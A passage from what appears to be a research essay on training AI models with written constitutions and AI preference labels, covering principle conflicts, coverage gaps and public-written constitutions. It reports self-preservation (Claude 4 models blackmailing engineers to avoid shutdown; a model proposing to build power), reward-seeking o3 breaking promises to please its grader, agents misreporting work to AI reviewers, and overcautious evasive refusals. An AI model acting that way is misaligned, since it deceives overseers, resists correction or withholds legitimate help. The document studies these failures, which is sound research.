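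A model can therefore learn values that its constitution doesn't contain, and nobody can identify those values by reading the constitution or a single label.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is weaker for some principles than for others. "Be helpful" leaves a great deal open, while a checklist item that requires exactly five artefacts leaves almost nothing open. The argument shows that general principles leave room for discretion, but not how much. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues' finding that many pairs fall under conflict or indifference, but that finding came from 21 very broad principles.

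Razeghi also argues that a longer list can't close the gap, because the model must still decide which principle takes precedence and what to do when none clearly applies. This is a persuasive argument that discretion can't be removed altogether, but longer lists could still be useful, since each added principle might settle many cases. According to Buyl and colleagues, adding principles leaves fewer pairs of responses on which all are indifferent but probably creates more conflicts, while narrower principles conflict less but are more often indifferent.

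Hart and Dworkin disagreed about how judges should decide cases that the existing rules don't settle. Their disagreement bears on whether a label can be wrong when principles conflict. Hart thought the court has to balance competing interests, and that more than one balance may be legitimate. On this view, the two labellers in the invented table may both be right about pair 7. Dworkin thought the judge must look for the decision that best fits the law's principles as a whole. If he is right, one of the labellers has probably made a mistake, and reading the whole constitution more carefully might show which one.

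The comparison with judges also has limits, because a court gives reasons, follows precedent and can be overruled on appeal. A feedback model may write out its reasoning, but a reward model trained on its labels receives only the verdicts. Developers could borrow some of these safeguards, such as precedent, by giving the feedback model earlier rulings on similar conflicts as examples.

Razeghi describes another limit of any study of fixed answer pairs. A chatbot faced with an unclear request can ask a question, refuse or give a partial answer, but the dataset may contain none of these responses. If a model asks for clarification in 30% of its replies and the dataset has no such replies, a failure rate measured on the dataset could be off by as much as 30 percentage points. Razeghi proves a general bound on this error, which grows with the difference between the model's answers and those in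 the dataset.

### Ranking the principles

Ranking the principles in the order "avoid harm", "refer to experts", "be helpful" would give every conflict in the invented table a definite answer. The ranking came from Labeller 1's choices, yet Labeller 1 would still have to change two of six labels, on pairs 8 and 9. Only pair 4 would remain open, because no principle favours either of its answers.

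Even without a ranking, Bai and colleagues' random draw weighs principles crudely. On pair 5, two of the three principles favour A, so a draw would produce A two times in three. Over many similar pairs, the reward model learns something like a vote in which each principle counts once. A developer who expressed the same concern in two principles would double its weight, perhaps without meaning to.

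A strict ranking has the opposite fault, because the lower principles never count. A slightly safer answer would beat one that is far more useful. Some principles may deserve absolute priority, and Buyl and colleagues give the European prohibition of torture as an example, but others do not. Medical ethics deliberately leaves its main principles unranked, as *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* notes, and reasonable doctors resolve conflicts between those principles differently.

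Even a strict ranking needs interpretation when the top principle supports both sides. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are ranked. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or to allow harm through inaction. During a deadly epidemic, a couple who didn't know about the lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out because confinement had become the greater risk. The ranking didn't help because the first law could justify either choice. This was one conversation with an old model, but the law itself is ambiguous.

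Models may also fail to follow a ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. Putting a model's own ranking into its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking. A few small models improved somewhat, but many models got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. In earlier work they cite, a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six.

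These rankings came from the models, and a model might follow a developer's ranking better. Training on a ranking may also work where prompting does not. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) cites work in which models' value preferences changed with context. A single fixed ranking would describe such a model poorly, whether the model or a developer wrote it.

### Defining the principles more narrowly

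Another approach is to rewrite the principles so they leave less room for disagreement. He and colleagues automated this for five contested rules. One language model proposed new wordings. Another judged each answer 12 times under each wording, each time with a different instruction for interpreting rules, adapted from legal practice. The researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement, measured as entropy, which here is 0 when all 12 verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly.

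| Original rule: "Your response must..." | Revised rule: "Your response must..." | Entropy before | Entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

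The reductions held on 5,000 conversations the researchers had set aside. Most of the seven people who reviewed the final wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revised torture rule is easier to satisfy. An answer about cooking doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one.

This kind of clarity may have little value for preference labels. If nearly every ordinary answer complies, the rule will seldom favour one over another. Indifference then replaces disagreement, a trade-off that Buyl and colleagues predicted. All 12 verdicts also came from Qwen2.5-32B, so the experiment shows only that one model became more consistent under different instructions. As He and colleagues acknowledge, consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its writers intended.

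They also kept the rules unchanged and told all five judge models how to interpret them, for example narrowly or broadly. On the five rules that divided the models most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without such an instruction. The best instruction varied by rule, and only a few of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

Adding detail to a principle can make it clearer, but it can also change the standard that judges apply. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a longer prompt with examples lowered the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who adds definitions to a constitution should therefore check which verdicts change, as well as whether the judges agree more often.

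### Ties and soft labels

A developer can also give the pair a soft label of 0.5, which trains the reward model to treat the two answers as equally good. Forcing a choice would train it to favor one answer when the principles don't support a preference.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that forcing raters to choose one answer can hide whether they disagree. Suppose 100 people label the same pair. If 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B, they split 50–50. If all 100 find both answers acceptable and pick at random, they split about the same way, although the first case is a real dispute and the second is harmless. Letting people mark every answer they find acceptable would separate the two cases. The paper proves that, even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can recover this fuller information from forced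 choices unless the options already cover every combination, for example by including "both".

The loss also affects which judge a developer selects. If people who find both options acceptable tend to pick one and a judge tends to pick the other, the judge's agreement rate with people will make it look worse than it is. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, judges selected using one human rating per item with a full set of options were as good as those selected using three forced-choice ratings per item.

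Soft labels only partly solve the problem, because a model that always resolves a conflict the same way can be highly confident in its choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging over a judge's possible verdicts consistently worked better than taking the most likely one. It also found that step-by-step reasoning can collapse the spread of verdicts, as it did for Bai and colleagues. The probabilities of a feedback model that reasons first may therefore reveal little about close cases.

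Letting models explicitly declare a tie changes the results much more. Mahajan and colleagues first made 24 models pick one of two values or actions, then also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When comparing values in the abstract, every model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time, and some always did. In the dilemmas, the models varied widely. The Llama models mostly kept picking one option, Gemma 3 4B declared equal preference in about 70% of cases, and versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model were neutral in nearly all of them.

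Whether a model seems to act on its stated values depends on which questions allow neutral answers. The researchers compared each model's ranking of values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. When models had to choose a side in both, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and excluded them from the ranking, so the model's definite answers predicted its behaviour fairly well. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This drop is weak evidence about the models' values because too few definite choices remained to build a reliable ranking.

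A model that answers neutrally may still have a preference. Its developers may have trained it to sound balanced on moral questions, and it might lean one way when it writes an answer itself. The dilemmas were designed to be hard, so ordinary answer pairs should produce fewer ties. But a developer who gave a tie option to a judge like the Mistral model would get almost no usable labels on hard conflicts, and would have to find another way to decide them.

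## Failures the constitution's authors did not foresee

Some failures involve a problem that the constitution's authors did not have in mind, whereas a conflict between two principles involves concerns they had at least considered. Bai and colleagues wrote their 16 principles to make an assistant harmless, and did not target statements about its own survival or power. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used the same principles to train a 175-billion-parameter model. When they asked it what it would do if people might take away something essential to its survival, its typical answer listed several strategies, including "building up my own power to deter others".

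The AI labels did not create this problem, since a model trained only on human labels for helpfulness gave a similar answer that added force and deception. The AI labels reduced such statements somewhat, but many remained because the principles behind the labels did not cover them.

### The coverage argument

There is a general argument that every constitution will have gaps like this.

1. A constitution is a finite text, and its authors write it with known problems in mind.
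2. The answers that a feedback model may have to compare are unlimited, and they change as models gain abilities and developers put them to new uses.
3. Some pairs will therefore differ in a way that matters but that no principle mentions.
4. Training still needs a label for those pairs, so the feedback model's defaults decide it. These are the preferences it would have without the constitution.

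The third step follows from the first two only if the constitution's authors also cannot predict which features of an answer will matter, because a finite sentence can cover unlimited cases, as "list exactly five artefacts" covers every possible list. That assumption is plausible, and more so during training, because reinforcement learning tends to find the kinds of bad answer that the principles fail to penalise. A constitution that works on 99% of ordinary pairs could do much worse on the answers a model gives after long training.

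The label may still be right despite the fourth step, because a capable feedback model has learned from pretraining that blackmail is bad, whether or not a principle mentions it. But the constitution's authors no longer control the label, and they usually don't know that they don't.

A gap in the constitution can also produce a wrong label when the feedback model follows a written principle rather than its own defaults. Under a principle that favours friendliness, the model will prefer an answer with a needless compliment, even if the principle was meant only to discourage rudeness. Letting the model declare a tie would not help, because the principle as written clearly favours one answer.

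### Can one general principle cover everything?

One way to address unforeseen failures is to write a principle so broad that it covers every case. Kundu and colleagues tested this with nine versions of the instruction to do what is best for humanity, drawing one at random for each label. They compared the resulting reward model with one trained on principles aimed at five specific traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. Both used the same feedback model, questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

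The researchers then had the reward models choose between a safe and a risky reply to questions about these and related traits. For some traits, general principles worked almost as well as specific ones. The general principles did worst on self-identity, where the reward model chose the safe reply only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

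The general principles also covered ordinary harm. On 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful, a reward model trained with these principles on a wider range of questions did better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

This shows that a broad principle can work on problems it does not mention. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen problems, because the researchers knew which traits they would measure. Several of the nine versions contrast the good of humanity with an AI's own interests or goals, and the training questions covered the five traits or other traits that a model had generated from them. A stronger test would apply a principle to a problem discovered after the principle was written.

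The general principles were also effective only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, and did much worse at 52 billion and below. Current models are more capable at a given size, so the threshold is probably lower now, but a small reward model could still fall below it.

Even when a principle names a trait, the labels provide little information about it if the two answers do not differ in that trait. Kundu and colleagues got better results when a small model wrote the answers than when a large one did, and they suspect the small model's answers varied more in meaning. The large model's answers may have differed mainly in structure, in which case the labels reflected the feedback model's preference for one structure over another.

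The main drawback of a general principle is that someone has to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues' approach leaves this to the AI, which they call "a potentially huge problem", and they expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era. Caputo adds that bias in the interpretation may be hard to notice before a developer releases the model. The five judges that He and colleagues tested seldom all agreed on how to apply a similar principle. So although a general principle applies to every case, its meaning still depends on the feedback model's defaults.

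### Failures that no principle named

Kundu and colleagues trained one chatbot using only labels from the general principles, and it failed in a way they had not foreseen. It stopped expressing a desire for power, but after about 250 training steps it became increasingly evasive, and many of its answers began with "I am not designed to". The original model picked immortality when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, but the trained model declined to answer questions about preferences at all.

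The AI labels were one cause of the chatbot's evasiveness. None of the nine principles rewarded usefulness, and evasive answers rarely posed the risks to humanity that the principles targeted. A second chatbot, whose reward model also learned from human labels for helpfulness, did not become evasive. The problem was easy to miss because an automatic harmfulness score kept improving throughout training. It showed up only when crowdworkers, who were told to mark down evasiveness, compared the models' answers.

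Bai and colleagues saw a different failure after too much training. Some answers to harmful prompts became overly harsh, while others included stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When someone asked whether white people are superior, the model condemned racism and then told the user they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

All the harmlessness labels in that experiment came from a feedback model, so they probably affected the form the failure took. A kind phrase can reasonably decide a single comparison. Training then spread the phrase across most answers to such prompts, a pattern that no single label could show.

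Human labels can fail in the same way, because the instructions given to labellers also can't anticipate every failure. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and the trained model learned to give canned refusals, which are harmless.

Bai and colleagues reduced the harshness by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers. They judged the improvement by impression rather than measurement. They could write the new principles only because they had read the bad answers.

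A later failure at Anthropic came from the new use of models as agents. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their alignment training had used conversations without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* attributes the behaviour mainly to this, and suggests that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

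Anthropic's reward model did not reliably detect the misaligned behaviour either. The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained on the responses in which the AI behaved well. Selecting those responses with an LLM judge reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, and selecting them by reward model score gave a worse result. Anthropic believes the reward model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in this setting. The reward model may have been trained on human labels, AI labels or both, so the failure may not be specific to AI labels.

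### Models that learn to please their grader

Some failures can't be detected from a model's answers. One model might learn to do what its developers want, while another might learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. As long as the scoring process rewards the right behaviour, both models give the same answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They repeated this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities.

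| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. The training run included no safety training, so the percentages may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

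The experiment gives no evidence that AI preference labels caused this. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models learn to work out what the grader rewards because doing so earns high scores on many different tasks, an explanation that applies to any grader. But preference labels, whether from people or a model, would not have detected the problem either. If an honest model and a grader-pleasing model would both have written the winning answer, a principle against pleasing the grader gives no reason to choose one answer over another.

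Naming a problem in a constitution may not be enough, even when a reviewer could in principle see it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the agents had done work they had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. The account is based on one researcher's experience and gives no rate, but it suggests that some failures would persist even if a constitution mentioned them.

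### Searching for gaps with disagreement

A constitution's authors can search for gaps they did not foresee. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.

1. They drew 150,000 pairs of values and had three models write requests that set the two values against each other. For each request, they added versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios.
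2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. For each value, the researchers scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it).
4. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which would result if six models scored 6 on a value and the other six scored 3. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000.

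Models from different developers may diverge just because the developers want different things, so the researchers looked more closely at five OpenAI models, which share a published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole specification and judged whether the models' answers complied. An answer failed if most judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
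| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When five models try different approaches and all fail, Zhang and colleagues see a sign of faults in the specification, because perhaps no answer could have passed. For example, a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Refusing it violates the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering it violates a safety rule.

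The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because failures of every kind became more common. When at least one model failed, all five did so in 4.6% of cases in the random set and 6.2% in the set that divided the OpenAI models. With 1,000 scenarios in each set, that difference could be due to chance. Selecting for high disagreement clearly yields difficult scenarios, but whether it singles out those where the specification is at fault is less clear. The scenarios were also designed to force a hard choice, so even the 1.1% rate does not describe ordinary use.

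The judges' disagreements with each other are more relevant to labelling. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while the other two flagged about 36% each.

In one scenario, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. O3 passed the answer because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established science. The specification evidently does not settle whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate, though adding a sentence could fix that.

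The judges could also agree on a verdict that would be useless as a preference label. In another scenario, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges found that all the answers complied with the specification, so their verdicts did not favour the more useful refusals.

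### Why agreement does not prove coverage

Disagreement between judges given the same constitution can reveal a gap in it. If the text settled the case and every judge read it competently, they would agree. When the text leaves the case open, each judge falls back on its own defaults, which may differ.

The reverse inference is much weaker. Suppose that no principle covers a case and that each of three judges independently has a 90% chance of choosing answer A by default. The probability that all three agree is

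$$0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$$

so a search for disagreement would miss nearly three in four of these gaps. If the judges had exactly the same bias, as they might towards model-written text, it would miss them all.

Models can also all behave in a way that their specification appears to forbid. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because the specification includes a similar example about a tobacco company and says that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. One could reply that models should also be factually accurate under the specification. What it requires here is therefore open to question, even though all five models responded the same way.

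A search for gaps can find them only in the scenarios it includes. Zhang and colleagues took the values for their test from conversations with Claude and had language models write the requests. Those models refused to write many of the more dangerous requests, so the test underrepresents serious biological and chemical risks.

### Patching the constitution where judges disagree

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) use disagreements between models to revise constitutions for content moderation at Cisco. They write a separate constitution for each category of harm, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Models from several developers use these constitutions to label real conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and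 drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then label the same conversations again to check whether the amendment worked.

Berlin and Swanda tested the finished constitutions on ChatGPT conversations they had not used for the revisions. The table shows how often four models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone in the conversation intended harassment.

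| Model | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations, one-paragraph definition | Disagreements per 1,000 conversations, full constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The top row shows the largest improvement in the study, a 57-fold reduction. Other improvements were much smaller. For example, disagreements between Gemini and Opus over whether a conversation contained hate speech fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

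Some of the remaining disagreements come from GPT-5.4 Nano's errors rather than a gap in the constitution. Nano often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed in the text. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not.

The reduction came largely from explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility directed at an AI. An exclusion makes judges agree that a conversation is harmless, even in cases its authors did not foresee. If a pupil wrote a cruel story about an invented character whom the whole class would recognise as a real person, every judge might apply the fiction exclusion and pass it. The amendment would then have left a gap that disagreement among the judges could no longer reveal.

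Even after the revisions, the three most capable models disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same constitution, and a person could decide between them only by applying their own view of how suspicious to be of the user. The constitutions already included a setting for how cautious the judge should be, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently.

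Long constitutions are also harder for people to use. On a standard set of harmful requests, three people who had read the constitution for non-violent crime disagreed on 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three language models. Berlin and Swanda think people cannot keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. If so, each amendment makes it a little harder for people to check the labels. These labels were all yes-or-no verdicts on one category. A preference label requires weighing everything that differs between two answers, so the same method might leave many more cases unresolved.

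### Recovering the principles behind the labels

A developer can also work backwards, inferring principles from the labels and comparing them with the written ones. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the short list of principles $c$ that best lets a language model $M$ reproduce a set of labels:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\bigl(p_o,\ p_M(c)\bigr) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

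Here $p_o$ denotes the original labels, $p_M(c)$ the labels the model gives when it follows the list, and $n$ the maximum number of principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choice in each labelled pair. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests which choice each would support in every pair, and discards those that do not help.

Findeis and colleagues first tested their method for recovering principles from preference labels on labels that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched these rules. In a harder test, the researchers reversed a set of human labels and gave the method 65 of the resulting pairs. With the recovered principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of reversed labels it had not seen, compared with 27% without them.

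A recovered principle that is missing from the written constitution may be a preference that nobody intended. But the recovered list is a summary that loses information, and a different list might explain the labels equally well. It is especially likely to miss rare problems because, by default, the method discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. Suppose one principle applies to 8 pairs in 100 and predicts all 8 labels correctly, while another applies to 60 and predicts 33 correctly and 27 incorrectly. The method drops the first, even though its net score (correct minus incorrect predictions) is 8 and the second's is 6.

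The model that proposes the principles may also miss a preference it shares with the labeller. *Beyond Preferences* adds information by drawing principles from the reasons people give for their choices.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, start from the written text, which makes the comparison more direct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Three open models then scored answers on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments, and also ranked the answers under the constitution's guidance. From these rankings, the researchers estimated a weight $w_k$ for each item, so that an answer with item scores $s_k$ receives the reward

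$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means letting the user's stated opinion sway an assessment, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B's rankings and close to zero for Qwen3 14B's, but positive for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma's labels therefore rewarded sycophancy, and an ordinary reward model would have learned this without anyone noticing. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight to penalise sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

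An itemised reward can also block some biases that nobody has noticed. Gaebler and colleagues altered labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the itemised reward hardly changed. One item measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but no item could represent a preference for the stereotype, so the reward model had little way to learn it.

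The protection works only if the bias isn't correlated with another item on the list. The reward also ignores any good quality that the list omits. The researchers trained on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set, which gives a model much less opportunity to exploit omissions than reinforcement learning does.

### Explaining reasons instead of listing rules

Authors can also explain in a constitution why they want certain behaviour, hoping that a model will apply the reasons to new cases. For example, if a principle favoured friendly answers "so that people feel respected", a feedback model could infer that stock reassurance defeats this purpose, even if the authors had never seen such answers.

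Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives Claude reasons as well as rules. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and put its length at 20,000 words. Lawfare counts only seven absolute prohibitions, alongside at least 14 values that Claude has to weigh against one another. The constitution leaves room for more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic says these guidelines often contain knowledge that Claude lacks by default, which it could not get from reasons that only explain what matters.

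The best evidence that including reasons in training helps comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail and similar behaviour. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma. 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of alignment.

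Claude produced the advice by rewriting each draft answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the misaligned rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A model given a constitution that includes explanations can therefore produce training data that helps in situations well beyond those in the data.

That data, however, consisted of written answers, not preference labels. A feedback model might use the constitution's explanations to choose well in a new case, but a reward model trained only on those choices may learn to reward a simpler feature that the chosen answers share, such as a cautious tone.

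Developers can give the trained model the reasons directly by training it on documents about the constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

The evidence on whether such effects last is mixed. Anthropic found that the improvement from its documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of another set of documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about well-behaved AIs led to similar results as documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests,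 any of which could explain the difference.

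## Whether human input repairs the labels

So far, most of the people who have written constitutions for AI have worked for AI developers. One proposal for repairing AI labels is to let the public, or the people of one country, write the principles instead. Another is to have people provide the labels again, at least in some cases.

### A constitution written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes in all. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

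A statement needed more than a simple majority to enter the constitution. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' agreement rates, and they kept the statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would score only 0.475 and fail, although nearly 80% of all participants agreed with it.

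The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions that begin "Choose the response that...". About half of the ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

They then trained one model with each constitution, using Bai and colleagues' method and keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When people rated the models' helpfulness and harmlessness, the largest difference was equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The clearest effect was on a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the reduction was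 comparatively large for disability.

The public constitution did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On questions from American opinion surveys, its answers matched every political group's less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted that, since people can prefer an impartial chatbot to one that shares their views. With only one training run per constitution, chance could also explain some of the differences.

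### The same feedback model reads the new text

The experiment shows that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour even if the labelling process stays the same. It doesn't show how closely the model follows the new text, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

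Much still depends on the feedback model. Huang and colleagues did not say how to resolve conflicts between principles, and the principles that Buyl and colleagues took from this project often favoured neither answer. Selecting statements by consensus also removes the ones that divide people, so the constitution does not cover those questions and the labels depend on the feedback model's own defaults.

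Caputo objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The two-group score partly addresses this, because it lets a large minority block a principle. But a community that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, too few to form a voting group of its own. A minority also cannot use the score to get a principle adopted. A rule about reclaimed words, for example, would need broad support from people who have never used them.

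The Swiss language model Apertus shows how much labels can depend on the model that scores the answers. According to *Apertus* (2025), the project team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism, and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Among those who took a side, 93% to 99% agreed with each article. For controversial topics, Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored each answer from 1 to 9 against the whole charter. For other topics, the team used a reward model built on Meta's Llama.

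The residents approved the charter's wording, not the scores. To check the scores, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps and tested whether the same model ranked the versions in the right order. This test shows that the model can recognise flaws it introduced itself, but not that Swiss people would agree with its choice between two competent answers about immigration or neutrality, where the charter leaves room for interpretation.

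Training four models, one for each combination of two constitutions and two feedback models, could separate the effect of the constitution from that of the feedback model acting as judge. Huang et al. changed only the constitution, while He et al. gave the same rules to five judges, which often disagreed about how to apply them. So for broad principles, the choice of judge could matter as much as who writes the constitution.

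### National constitutions that record disagreement

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to keep disagreement in the text. They have publicly funded national models in mind and use Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them and review them regularly. Each provision would have one of three labels:

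- Settled: the committee agrees on the wording.
- Contested: people still disagree after an informed discussion, the disagreement is about values, and it follows social groups rather than individuals. The constitution then prints a minority version with the same standing as the main one.
- Underdetermined: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of different countries conflict.

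When the two versions of a contested provision favour different answers, a developer could improve the preference labels by giving the pair a soft label of 0.5 or sending it to a person, instead of letting the feedback model choose an answer. Beltoft and colleagues leave this decision to the developer. The feedback model would still have to detect that a contested provision applies.

A constitution written for one country could also supply some of the context the feedback model lacks. A developer training a model for Denmark can tell the feedback model that the user is probably Danish and describe Danish customs in the constitution. This may not be enough where tastes differ, since AI judges barely changed their ratings of images when told to rate them as an American would.

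Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether hostile citizens could take over the process. They gave half of the committee seats to developers, whom they assumed to be honest. When hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 90% of the adopted text remained harmless in nearly every run until those citizens made up more than 55% of the population. Flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement was less dangerous to the text but delayed good proposals.

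Much of this resilience comes from the developers' seats. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time and a hostile member 95% of the time. If $h$ is the hostile share of the committee, the expected vote for a harmful provision is

$$0.15(1-h) + 0.95h$$

which passes one half when $h$ is about 0.44. Hostile citizens reach that share much sooner if citizens hold all the seats. When developers held three quarters of them, hostile citizens had almost no effect, but then citizens had little power either. The simulation also cannot show whether the text would change any labels, because it involved no language model. Beltoft and colleagues assume that developers can align a model with such a document and ask only how to write it.

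### The objection that people are no better

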